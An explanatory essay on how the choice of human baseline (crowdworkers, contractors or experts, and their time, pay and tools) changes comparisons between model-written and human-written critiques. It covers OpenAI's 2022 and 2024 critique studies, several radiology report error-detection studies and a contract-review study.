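# How the choice of human baseline affects comparisons of model-written and human-written critiques

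## What is a human baseline in a critique study?

A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with a piece of work, such as a computer program, a summary or a scientific paper. The person or model that writes it is the critic. Language models now write many critiques. AAAI, a large AI conference, ran an AI reviewer on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting, according to Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. AI developers also want good critics because they train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and a rater who overlooks an error rewards it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, therefore trained models at OpenAI to write critiques that would help raters notice what they had missed.

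A model's score, such as finding 60 out of 100 errors, means little by itself, so researchers usually give the same task to people for comparison. The human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people under stated conditions. These people mostly come from three groups. Crowdworkers pick up short tasks through an online marketplace, usually with little screening or training. Contractors are screened and trained, and do rating or review work on an ongoing basis. Domain experts work professionally in the subject, like a biologist who reviews a biology paper. A claim such as "the model finds more flaws than humans do" doesn't specify which group the humans came from or how long they had.

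### How a head-to-head study runs

Suppose someone asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder `/safedir`, and the resulting program checks that the file's full path starts with the characters `/safedir`. A file in a neighbouring folder named `/safedir-old` would also pass this check. A critique would quote the line, explain the flaw and perhaps suggest a safer comparison. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) includes a critique of this kind by CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to review code.

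In a head-to-head study, a model and a person each critique the same program, and the person doesn't see the model's critique. A grader (a person or another model) then judges both critiques without knowing who wrote which. McAleese and colleagues asked each grader to mark four critiques of one program from 1 to 7 on whether the critique caught a particular bug, whether it missed anything severe, whether it contained a trivial complaint or an invented problem, and how good it was overall. Blind grading limits how much a grader's opinion of machines affects the marks, but a grader may still guess the author from a critique's length and layout.

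### Three jobs for the humans

People do three jobs in a critique study. Some write the critiques that are compared with the model's, some grade the critiques, and some establish which flaws are real. One group can do all three, as a single pool of contractors did for McAleese and colleagues. Kim and colleagues used different people as writers and graders. Their human critiques were the official reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. 45 scientists from matching fields graded each criticism in those reviews and in reviews by three AI models. People use the phrase "human evaluation" for all three jobs, even though poor work distorts the result differently in each.

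If the human critics hurry or work outside their field, they write worse critiques, so the human score falls and the model's lead grows by the same amount.

Random grading errors need not favour either side, and they mostly shrink any difference between the model's score and the humans'. Biased grading is a bigger worry. McAleese and colleagues expected contractors to have trouble checking obscure claims, and noted that style sways preferences. Length is a likely source of bias. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of feedback to learners, notes that several earlier comparisons in which models beat instructors had set short human comments against much longer model-written ones. In its own data, longer feedback tended to score slightly better. A grader who rewards length favours whichever critic writes more, which is often the model. In the training data of McAleese and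 colleagues, model critiques averaged 310 tokens (word fragments) and human ones 126. Grading remains a problem even with experts. When a second scientist regraded 27 of Kim and colleagues' papers, the two graders agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was.

Researchers also need to determine which flaws are real. A known flaw is an error they know is there beforehand, because someone inserted it or had already found and confirmed it. The advantage of inserting a flaw is that the person who did it knows exactly what it is. Saunders and colleagues asked people to write deliberately misleading summaries, then had the same people check whether other people's critiques covered the intended flaw.

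However, a planted flaw is not always a real one. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used language models to make small edits meant to damage published machine-learning experiments, working from descriptions of them, and recruited validators with graduate-level training in the field to check a sample. They estimate from this check that 86% of the items are valid. For most items that failed, the validators agreed that the edit changed the experiment but not that it made it clearly worse. If a critique study used such a list of planted flaws, a perfect critic, who reports every real flaw and nothing else, would score about 86%.

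A list can also omit real flaws, and the resulting bias depends on who compiled it. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark that gives a model credit for coverage only when it raises a problem that human reviewers had raised. In their main study, about 26% of the models' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. Graders judged about 82% of those criticisms correct, but they would earn no credit for coverage on the benchmark. Saunders and colleagues compared the helpfulness of human and model critiques only on answers in which a person had already found a flaw. Both approaches favour people, as does that of McAleese and colleagues, who asked contractors to plant bugs that a model critic had missed at least once in three attempts.

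### Detection rate, false alarms and preference rate

The detection rate is the share of known flaws that a critic points out:

detection rate = known flaws found ÷ all known flaws

The share of real flaws caught ignores everything else in the critique, so a critic who complained about every line of a program would score 100%. Researchers therefore also count false alarms, which are reported flaws that are not real. They give these as a share of all reported flaws, or as the share of critiques with at least one false alarm.

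In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI reviewers but no human critics. They inserted 357 errors into copies of 30 recent papers and counted how many each system caught. They also ran the systems on unaltered copies, which may contain errors of their own, so they used a combination of AI judges and mechanical checks to decide which complaints about those copies were false. The best systems caught 71% of the inserted errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine-learning papers, and most had false-positive rates below 10%. Almost every system caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones. A detection rate therefore depends on the set of flaws tested, and a human score on one set can't serve as a baseline for a model's score on another.

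The preference rate is how often graders prefer one critic's critique to the other's, with a tie usually counting as half. A rate of 50% means the graders favour neither critic overall. The measure is convenient because it needs no list of flaws, but it mixes correctness with clarity, tone and usefulness, so it depends more on the graders' taste than the other measures do. It can also give a different result from those measures. In 2024, graders preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs, even though the model's critiques contained far more trivial and invented problems.

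### The baseline as a bundle

Take any one of these measures and call the people's score on it h. It is tempting to treat h as a fact about human beings, like average height. But the researcher settles at least four things before anyone writes a critique: who the people are, how long they have, what they earn (and for what), and what they may use, for instance a search engine or a way to run the code. So the score is better written as

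h(group, time, pay, tools)

and if m is the model's score on the same flaws and the same measure, the result of the study is

result = m − h(group, time, pay, tools)

A positive result means the model is ahead on detection, while a negative result means it is ahead on false alarms, since fewer false alarms are better. In both cases, changing any of the four can change the result even if the model stays the same.

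Guides to human-machine comparison in other fields each cover part of this bundle. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) want researchers to match the human trials to the machine's and to report how many people took part, how expert they were and how much individuals varied. They add that novices, experts or a mixture can each be the right choice. *BetterBench* (2024), a checklist for AI benchmarks, includes whether a human score comes from an average or an expert group. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) also include how the people were recruited, how their test differed from the AI's and how the testers drew out their performance. That last item matters because a tired person on a flat fee and the same person with a bonus for each real bug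 could produce different values of h.

### When the choice of baseline can reverse the result

Across all the baselines that a researcher could reasonably have picked, h takes a range of values. The spread is the range from the lowest of them to the highest. A model that scores above the whole spread beats every baseline, and a model below it loses to every one. The choice of baseline can reverse the result only if the model's score lies inside:

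lowest h < m < highest h

When the model's score falls outside the range of human scores, the choice of baseline still changes the size of the lead, sometimes by a lot, but not who is ahead. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of language-understanding benchmarks, recommends that researchers publish each annotator's results so that readers can work out the best and worst scores and the gap between them, which an average alone doesn't show.

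In Kim and colleagues' data, the choice of human baseline determines whether the model comes out ahead on one measure, but affects only the size of its lead on another. For each paper, the scientists who graded the criticisms also named a top-rated and a lowest-rated human reviewer. On average, 92.3% of the top-rated reviewer's criticisms were correct and 79.1% of the lowest-rated reviewer's were, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from late 2025. The model's lead over the lowest-rated reviewers just misses statistical significance. On a stricter measure, the share of criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the top-rated reviewers and 36.2% for the lowest-rated. Because the same scientists graded the criticisms and ranked the reviewers, the gap between the top-rated and lowest-rated reviewers probably looks somewhat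 wider than it would with independent labels.

In a hypothetical example, a model finds 60 of the 100 known flaws in a set of programs. Four research teams each compare this model with a different human baseline, using the same programs, pay and tools.

| Human baseline (invented) | Flaws found by the people | Model minus people | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, 10 minutes | 30 | +30 | AI finds twice as many flaws as humans |
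| Contractors, 50 minutes | 45 | +15 | AI finds a third more flaws than paid reviewers |
| Experts, 50 minutes | 55 | +5 | AI edges past experts |
| Experts, four hours | 70 | −10 | Experts still find more flaws than AI |

Each headline matches the figures in its own row. The human baselines range from 30 to 70, and the model's 60 falls within that range, so whether the model comes out ahead depends on the baseline. If the model had found 75, all four teams would have put it ahead, with leads between 5 and 45. Without the team that gave its experts four hours, the highest baseline would be 55, and the three remaining studies would agree that the model wins. Their agreement would look robust, but it would only reflect that none of them gave the experts that long.

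Only some comparisons between rows isolate the cause of a gap. Crowdworkers and contractors differ in both training and time, so the 15-flaw gap between them could come from either or both. Contractors and experts had the same 50 minutes, so the 10-flaw gap between them comes from the difference in group. The two rows of experts differ only in time, which accounts for a gap of 15 flaws.

A hundred flaws is also a small sample. If we treat the two scores in each row as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 7 points. The model's five-point lead over the experts could easily be due to chance, and even the ten-point deficit falls short of the usual threshold for significance. A real team would want more flaws, or a flaw-by-flaw comparison, before claiming a reversal.

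### Typical people or the best people

Either a representative or a best-attainable baseline can be right, depending on the claim the study is meant to support. A representative baseline uses people and conditions typical of the work in practice. If the firm that owns the programs normally has contractors review them for 50 minutes, its representative baseline is 45, and the model improves on current practice. A best-attainable baseline is the strongest performance people can reach when they are well chosen, well paid, well equipped and given enough time. The closest figure in the table is 70, which is higher than the model's score.

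McAleese and colleagues used human critics who were representative of the contractors who worked on ChatGPT's training data. The researchers acknowledge that some people could surely outperform the models. A representative baseline has to specify which population it represents. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. That sample is sensible for a test of general mental abilities, but in a code review study it would consist mostly of people who cannot program.

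A different problem with the best-attainable baseline is that nobody knows when they have reached it. Eight hours might have yielded 75 flaws, and a pooled panel, in which several experts work separately and then merge their findings, might have yielded more. The 70 in the table is a lower bound on the number of flaws people can find.

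## Who were the humans in OpenAI's critique studies?

OpenAI published two studies that compared its models' critiques with critiques by people it paid. In the June 2022 study, the people wrote more helpful critiques than the model. In the June 2024 study, graders preferred a model's critiques, and the model also caught more bugs. The models are long out of date. To interpret either result as evidence about people, we need to know who these people were, what the researchers asked them to do, and who graded the critiques.

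### 2022: hourly contractors and short summaries

The critics in the study by Saunders and colleagues were contractors whom OpenAI paid by the hour. All were fluent in English and most were native speakers. The researchers sent them instructions over Slack. As one check on quality, they gave about 5% of the tasks to ten people each and looked at how well their rankings agreed.

The contractors reviewed short summaries, each covering one aspect of a story, a Wikipedia article or a web page. In one example, the summary says that a story takes place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that it is set in a video game. Noticing this error takes no professional training. OpenAI's own account of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), describes the task as one that people understand well and finish in about ten minutes.

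In one experiment, contractors looked for flaws in summaries either alone or with eight model-written critiques to consult. They had no time limit, and the researchers told them to take long enough to cover all possible critiques of a summary at least 90% of the time. But the researchers also told them to read only as much of the source text as they needed, and reading less makes it harder to find every flaw. In an earlier version of the experiment, unassisted contractors spent a little over six minutes on each summary and wrote 0.74 critiques, on average. The source texts in the main experiment ran to roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, and an ordinary reader needs about six minutes to read 1,500. If the earlier texts were as long, many contractors can't have read them in full.

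The deliberately misleading summaries give some idea of how thorough the contractors were. The writers of these summaries aimed for severe flaws that a reader would be slow to notice. Unassisted contractors found the intended flaw 27% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. They therefore missed about three in four of the planted flaws, although the researchers had asked them for nearly complete coverage. The 90% instruction shows how much effort the researchers requested, not how well the contractors did. The writers also judged 73% of the unassisted critiques valid, so about one in four was a false alarm.

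With the model's help, contractors found 45% of the intended flaws. The model had learned to write critiques by imitating contractors from the same pool, so its comments were mostly ones they could have written themselves. That suggests contractors missed many of the flaws through inattention rather than inability. Saunders and colleagues similarly describe the model as a way to make their contractors more careful.

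A person wrote the final critiques in every condition, so none of these figures compares a person with a model. The 27% is a human score with no corresponding model score.

A second experiment did compare human-written and model-written critiques. Contractors marked individual critiques as helpful or unhelpful. The critiques came from people, the best critique model, and models without special training in critique. The best critique model's critiques were more helpful than the other models' but "substantially less helpful" than the people's. The 90% instruction was part of the first experiment, so we can't infer from it how long the human critics in the second one took.

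### 2024: Python contractors and fifty minutes

For the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues drew their critics from the contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique, roughly eight times as long as the unassisted contractors in 2022, and could run the code and consult reference manuals. They declined 4% of tasks, typically because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken.

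Fifty minutes is a fair amount of time for what they had to read. The programs were short ChatGPT answers, with no other files or larger codebase to navigate. Answers in the training data with planted bugs averaged about 400 tokens, perhaps a few dozen lines.

The researchers used two sets of known flaws. The "detected" bugs were clear errors that ChatGPT had made itself and that an earlier contractor had pointed out when giving the answer a low score. Contractors had planted the "inserted" bugs in ChatGPT's code. The two sets produced different preference rates, which are easy to mix up.

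| Comparison in the 2024 study | Bug set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against people, preference | Detected | 63% for CriticGPT |
| CriticGPT against people, preference | Inserted | More than 80% for CriticGPT |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT, preference | Detected | 63% for CriticGPT |
| Models against people, bugs caught | Inserted | Models well ahead |
| Models against people, false alarms and trivial complaints | Both | People well ahead |

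The 63% figure is in the abstract and covers detected bugs. The figure of more than 80% is in the introduction, in a sentence about inserted bugs, and the chart behind it covers those bugs. The difference is large, since 63% means that graders favoured the model by odds of about 1.7 to 1, and 80% means 4 to 1. The exact value on detected bugs is 62.8%, with a 69% interval from 60.5% to 65.1%. The more usual 95% interval would run from roughly 58% to 67%, which still excludes an even split.

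OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), also contains a 63% figure, but this is the rate at which CriticGPT's critiques were preferred over ChatGPT's, not over critiques written by people. The two figures happen to round to the same value.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, when prompted for a critique, both caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The paper shows the rates as bars without printing the values. Because ChatGPT had no special training as a code critic, such training can't be the only reason the models outperformed the contractors.

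The contractors raised fewer false alarms partly because they made fewer comments, which also made them less likely to catch bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims are more likely to catch a given bug but also contain more invented problems. CriticGPT flagged four passages per program on average in its standard setting, and the researchers could raise or lower that number. Some of the detection gap may therefore come from how sure a critic had to be before commenting.

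The researchers didn't know which balance between the two kinds of error would be best for training data. For a later code reviewer meant for working programmers, OpenAI chose caution. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, accepted a somewhat lower detection rate in return for fewer false alarms. They add that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice", having been meant for simpler tasks. Their measure of what a reported bug is worth is

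value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The 2024 results don't show whether the contractors or the model would save more time, because the study didn't measure how long comments take to check or how much time missed bugs and false alarms waste. Suppose an unreported bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A contractor who reports one real bug and nothing else saves 55 minutes, while a model that reports the same bug and three invented ones saves 10. If the contractor misses the bug, the model saves more time despite its three false alarms.

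### Why the contractors fell behind

McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques and offered three explanations for the deficit, in order of importance. The contractors wrote shorter reviews, with fewer comments than when a model helped them. They sometimes lacked the domain knowledge a task required, for example of a particular Python library. Some of the planted bugs were hard to spot. The researchers ranked these explanations by judgement and didn't run an experiment that changed one factor while holding the others fixed.

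The ranking makes it harder to treat the contractors' score as a human limit. If short reviews were the main problem, the same people might have done better with firmer instructions to list everything, or with more reason to keep looking. Fixing gaps in library knowledge would take different people, or a better match between people and programs. Letting contractors decline tasks could have provided that match, but they seldom declined, and typically for other reasons. Of the three explanations, only the difficulty of the bugs would hold back every group, and presumably some groups less than others.

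The table of training-data lengths from McAleese and colleagues doesn't really bear on the first explanation, although it appears to support it. Model critiques in the table average 310 tokens and human ones 126, and the longest 5% start at 704 and 284 tokens respectively. But the human texts appear to be notes in which contractors described bugs they had just planted. The table's totals are consistent with this. Dividing total tokens by average length gives about 7,300 questions, 7,300 human critiques and 22,000 model critiques, or one human text and three model texts per program. That matches the training procedure, in which a contractor planted a bug, described it, and then ranked the description against three model critiques.

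A person who has just planted a bug doesn't have to search for it or mention any other problems in the program, so we can't use the 126 tokens to judge how long the competing human reviews were. The evidence that those reviews were short comes from the researchers' reading of them.

The researchers concede that it is "surely possible" to find people who would beat the models, but they defend their group as "a representative sample of the experienced contractors used in production". This defence fits the study's purpose, which was to find out whether a model could help with the work these contractors were already doing. Whether a representative sample is enough depends on the claim, and the paper's wording isn't always careful. The abstract refers to "human contractors paid for code review", but the conclusion says that models have passed the point where "typical humans" can consistently evaluate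 their output without help. The contractors' scores alone can't support that broader claim, and the conclusion also cites other evidence, including models' results on PhD-level science questions.

### Graders from the same pool

In the 2024 study, the contractors who wrote critiques and those who graded them came from the same pool, but McAleese and colleagues did not let contractors grade their own critiques in the evaluation. This precaution was justified because, when contractors ranked their own bug descriptions for the training data, they typically rated them higher than independent graders did.

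That rule removes self-promotion, but a contractor who doesn't know a Python library will still miss bugs that involve it. A grader who doesn't know it either may accept an invented complaint about the library or reject a true one. The researchers reduced this risk in both sets by showing graders a description of the known bug. A grader then only needs to decide whether the critique mentions that bug, and graders agreed more on this than on whether a critique was complete or contained trivial complaints. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, so the detection result is more reliable than the preference rates. More experienced reviewers also checked a random sample of the grading, covering 14% of tasks for the median contractor.

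A less obvious problem is that CriticGPT was trained to score well with the same pool of contractors who later graded it. Contractors from the pool rated thousands of critiques. OpenAI trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, and then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The main version of CriticGPT also generated 28 candidate critiques of each program and selected one using the reward model's score plus a bonus for the number of flagged passages. People from the same pool then compared the selected critique with a human one. The human critic had no comparable way to test drafts against predicted ratings.

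So some of CriticGPT's 63% may reflect how well its critiques suited these particular contractors' taste. Outside graders, such as engineers who maintain similar code for a living, might have liked the critiques less, or they might have liked them more if they could confirm obscure but correct comments that the contractors doubted. We can't tell which from the study. Graders' taste affects the detection results less, because the bug description specifies what to look for.

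The 2022 study had the same overlap. Contractors wrote the critiques the model learned from and also judged which critiques were helpful. They agreed about 75% of the time when they ranked critiques. But Saunders and colleagues trained their model to imitate human critiques, without rewarding it for high ratings. They note that such a model is unlikely to write a critique that none of the contractors would have written. The overlap therefore kept the 2022 model roughly at the contractors' level, but it gave the 2024 model a way to exceed that level, at least in the graders' judgment.

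### How earlier human finds shape the test

Both studies included flaws that a person had already found, which favours people even when a different person writes the critique. Suppose a set of programs contains 100 flaws, half of them obvious and half subtle. A person finds an obvious flaw 80% of the time and a subtle one 20% of the time, while a model finds 60% of each kind. One person searches first, and the flaws are sorted by whether that person found them. A second person and the model are then tested.

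| Invented test set | Found by the second person | Found by the model |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 flaws | 50% | 60% |
| The 50 flaws the first person found | 68% | 60% |
| The 50 flaws the first person missed | 32% | 60% |

The first person finds 40 obvious flaws and 10 subtle ones. A test made from those 50 contains mostly the kind that people are good at finding. With the same people, time and tools, the second person beats the model by 8 points on this test, whereas the model was 10 points ahead on the full set.

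The 2022 comparison of helpfulness used summaries from the middle row. This restriction had a sensible motive, since no criticism of a flawless summary is helpful. But it excluded every summary in which people had found no flaws and the model might have found some. The assistance experiment gives a rough idea of how many such summaries there could be. Unassisted contractors criticised 54% of the model-written summaries, and contractors with the model's suggestions criticised 78%. That 24-point difference overstates the number because it includes minor criticisms and some invalid ones. Even so, the restriction could have excluded many, and the human lead in 2022 is probably smaller than it looks.

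The detected bugs in the 2024 study also favor human critics. McAleese and colleagues say these bugs are usually easier for people, because a person has already caught them. Human critiques also scored better for completeness on this set than on the inserted bugs. The model's critiques were still preferred 63% of the time, so this bias can't explain the model's win and may have lowered that figure.

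The problem persisted after both studies. Trębacz and colleagues tested their 2025 reviewer on issues that people had already identified, and acknowledged that such a test can't show whether anything new the reviewer reports is correct.

One smaller experiment from 2024 is closer to the bottom row of the table. The researchers ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When the model reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found that the critique had identified something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated answers from the flawless group without any critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. This comparison probably exaggerates the model's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers in which the model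 reported a problem, and the reviewers were shown that alleged problem. The answers were also about the least favourable material for a human baseline, since one person had already found no flaws in them.

The inserted bugs are harder to classify. Each was supposed to get past a model critic at least once in three attempts. If a critic catches a bug with probability p on each independent attempt, the bug passes this check with probability

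1 − p³

A bug that the critic catches 90% of the time passes the check in about 27% of cases, and one it catches half the time passes in about 88%. The check removes many of the bugs that are easy for a model, which by itself favours the human critics. But the researchers didn't enforce it strictly, and they found the resulting bugs noticeably harder to spot, so the check probably hurt the human critics' results too.

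CriticGPT's training biases the comparison in the model's favour. Most of the programs it trained on contained bugs inserted in the same way, and the researchers saw that a version of CriticGPT did relatively better on inserted bugs and learned to overlook kinds of error that were rare among them. Ordinary ChatGPT had no such training, and contractors had picked many of the training bugs because ChatGPT missed them, yet it still caught far more inserted bugs than the human critics did. It is therefore hard to attribute the contractors' lower catch rate to CriticGPT's familiarity with the material, though the size of the gap on an unselected set of bugs is unknown.

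### Why the winner changed between 2022 and 2024

Human-written critiques beat model-written ones in OpenAI's 2022 study but lost to them in 2024. The record doesn't support the explanation that OpenAI picked weaker people the second time.

| | Saunders and colleagues, 2022 | McAleese and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Work under review | Short summaries | Short Python programs |
| People | Contractors fluent in English | Contractors with a median of five years of Python |
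| Time per item | About 6 to 10 minutes in the assistance experiment | About 50 minutes |
| Model | GPT-3 style | GPT-4 family |
| How the model learned | Imitating human critiques | Reward for critiques that contractors rate highly |
| Graders' task | Mark a critique helpful or not | Compare four critiques, with a known bug described |

It is debatable whether the 2024 contractors were a stronger or weaker baseline than the earlier group. They had more time and relevant experience, but they may have been weaker relative to their task. A fluent reader is already close to an expert at judging whether a summary of a short story is accurate, while a programmer with five years of Python experience isn't an expert on every library a program might use.

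Using m for the model's score and h for the human score, the change between the two studies is

(m₂₀₂₄ − h₂₀₂₄) − (m₂₀₂₂ − h₂₀₂₂) = (m₂₀₂₄ − m₂₀₂₂) − (h₂₀₂₄ − h₂₀₂₂)

The right-hand side separates the models' contribution from the people's. Neither can be calculated, because that would require both models and both groups of people to have reviewed the same work, with the same graders scoring their critiques on the same measure. The subtraction on the left has no clear meaning either, because the 2022 score is the share of critiques marked helpful, while the 2024 scores are preference and detection rates.

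Changing the model can change the result substantially even when the people stay the same. In the 2022 study, larger models wrote more helpful critiques. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to match a version of CriticGPT on inserted bugs.

Both studies varied whether the critics had a model's help, but neither gave the same flaws to a second group with more expertise, more time or better pay, so neither directly tested how those differences affect critiques. A separate test in 2024 gave contractors from the same pool a 20-minute limit, but they were picking the correct one of two programs, not writing critiques. To measure the effect of expertise, researchers have to give the same work to groups with different levels of expertise and grade the results in the same way.

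## Does the result change with the reviewers' expertise?

In a study from April 2024, Roman Gertz and colleagues at University Hospital Cologne gave the same radiology reports to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023, and to radiologists of three ranks. They took 200 reports on X-ray, CT and MRI scans and inserted 150 errors into half of them, including omissions, misspellings and mix-ups of left and right. The human readers were two senior radiologists, two attending physicians (qualified specialists) and two residents (doctors still training in the specialty). GPT-4 found 124 of the errors, or 82.7%. The human figures below come from the Radiological Society of North America's press release *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), except for the six-reader average, which is calculated from the others.

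| Human baseline | Errors found by people | GPT-4 minus people |
|---|---|---|
| Best senior radiologist | 94.7% | −12.0 points |
| Both senior radiologists, average | 89.3% | −6.7 points |
| All six readers, average | 83.1% | −0.4 points |
| Attending physicians and residents, average | 80.0% | +2.7 points |

GPT-4 does worse than the seniors alone, better than either the attending physicians alone or the residents alone, and nearly the same as all six readers together.

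Most of these gaps could be due to chance. The researchers reported that GPT-4 found fewer errors than the best reader, but they found no evidence that it differed from the other radiologists on average. A rough calculation, which treats the 150 errors as independent, is consistent with this and gives a standard error of about 4 points for the difference between two scores. The 12-point deficit against the best reader is about three times that, while the 6.7-point deficit against the seniors falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

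That doesn't show that GPT-4 and the seniors are equally good. The data are compatible with anything from the seniors leading by about 14 points to GPT-4 leading by about 1. The press release's headline describes GPT-4 as matching radiologists. In September 2026, the review article *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still described the 82.7% as "matching human readers". That phrase fits the average of the six readers but not the best reader.

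GPT-4 also took less time per report than the fastest radiologist, and its average cost for correcting a report was lower than the least expensive radiologist's.

### Readers from outside radiology

All six readers in Cologne were radiologists. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of people from a hospital in Wenzhou, China. Eight people and two models from 2024 and early 2025 read a mix of 100 error-free reports and 100 reports containing 120 errors that radiologists had made in their routine work.

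| Critic | Errors found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two senior radiologists | 78% | 0% |
| Two junior radiologists | 80% | 1% |
| Two physicians from other specialties | 66% | 13% |
| Two non-physicians | 38% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 4% |

DeepSeek-R1's leads of 3 and 5 points over the radiologists aren't statistically significant, but its leads over the other two groups are. The same score can therefore support either "AI performs about as well as specialists" or "AI finds twice as many errors as people", depending on the comparison group. People without radiology training also raised far more false alarms, so greater caution doesn't explain their lower detection rate.

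The type of error affects how much expertise matters. Zhou and colleagues separated serious errors, which could lead a clinician to misread the report, from less serious ones. Non-physicians found 32% of the serious errors, while both groups of radiologists found about 80%. The gap was much smaller for the less serious errors, where non-physicians found 53% and radiologists found 71% to 80%. Physicians from other specialties found 69% of the serious errors, not significantly fewer than the 80% DeepSeek-R1 found. Most of the model's lead over these physicians came from the less serious errors, of which it found 91% and they found 57%.

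The radiologists and DeepSeek-R1 tied overall, but they were better at finding different kinds of error. Junior radiologists found 84% of additions (content that shouldn't have been in the report), while DeepSeek-R1 found only 53%. DeepSeek-R1 found 93% of errors of meaning, while senior radiologists found 74%. A test set with more additions and fewer errors of meaning could have put the radiologists ahead, although these percentages are based on only 19 additions and 27 errors of meaning.

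Two features of the test set probably favoured the model. A junior radiologist first marked the errors, and models including DeepSeek-R1 then suggested further candidates for a senior radiologist to accept or reject. Errors that DeepSeek-R1 is good at detecting were therefore more likely to enter the answer key. The researchers also removed misdiagnoses, disputed reports and errors that someone would have to check against the scan, which are presumably the cases where a radiologist's training helps most.

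DeepSeek-R1 was slower than the slowest non-physician, taking 4.62 hours over the 200 reports (about 83 seconds each) compared with 3.6 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 0.44 hours. But DeepSeek-R1 was much cheaper per word of input, so it could still suit a hospital that checks its reports overnight.

### Experts who never took the test

Researchers sometimes compare a model with experts whose performance nobody has measured. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026), a board-certified radiologist and a resident planted four types of error in 256 radiology reports, producing 1,024 flawed versions. GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version) flagged 66.5% of them as containing an error, and Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, flagged 54.0%.

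Both models did worst on findings that are physically impossible. In one example, "calcifications" in the brain was changed to "metal calcifications". GPT-4.1 flagged such errors in 46% of CT reports and 34% of MRI reports. It did much better on inappropriate recommendations, such as an urgent scan for a patient with normal findings. It flagged 85% of these in X-ray reports.

Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues write that trained radiologists would rapidly spot the impossible statements. That is plausible for metal calcifications, but no radiologist read the reports under the same conditions as the models. Two other radiologists confirmed that the planted errors were plausible mistakes, which is a different task from finding them. For another type of error, the researchers changed the side of a brain lesion from right to left. A reader without the scan can notice this only if the report gives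 the correct side elsewhere.

The radiologists in Cologne missed 17% of the planted errors on average, so we can't assume that experts would score close to 100% here. Every report in the models' test contained an error, so the results don't include a false-positive rate. The researchers used a plain prompt with no examples and present the results as baseline performance, which better prompts might improve. The study provides evidence about which errors these two models miss, but not about how many of those errors people would miss.

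### Contract review, with senior lawyers as the answer key

Researchers can also use experts to decide which answers are right. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024), senior lawyers checked ten procurement contracts against a list of standards, and their majority view became the answer key. The human baseline came from junior lawyers and from outsourced reviewers, who do routine legal work for other firms. All the models tested date from 2023.

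The main measure was the F-score, which combines precision (the share of reported issues that match the key) with recall (the detection rate, measured against the key):

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F-score for spotting issues | F-score for locating them | Minutes per contract | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced reviewers | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 201 | $36.85 |
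| Junior lawyers | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 56 | $74.26 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 4.7 | $0.25 |
| GPT-4, 32k version | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 2.1 | $1.24 |

The outsourced reviewers and the November version of GPT-4 have almost the same F-score for spotting issues, but they make different mistakes. GPT-4 missed 9% of the issues in the key and the outsourced reviewers missed 18%, but 17% of the issues GPT-4 reported were wrong, compared with 7% of those the outsourced reviewers reported. Which is better depends on whether the client worries more about a missed clause or about time spent on false alarms.

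Martin and colleagues work at Onit, a legal software vendor, so they have a commercial interest in the result. This shows in how they describe small differences. They call GPT-4 "slightly better" than junior lawyers at spotting issues, based on a lead of 0.01, but dismiss as trivial the 0.03 by which the best model trailed outsourced reviewers at locating them. Ten contracts are too few for either difference to mean much.

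Martin and colleagues report that the outsourced reviewers agreed with one another perfectly, which is unusual for people who work separately. The reviewers may have conferred or followed a very detailed shared procedure, which would also fit the 201 minutes they spent on each contract. If they conferred, their score is closer to a team's than to a typical individual's.

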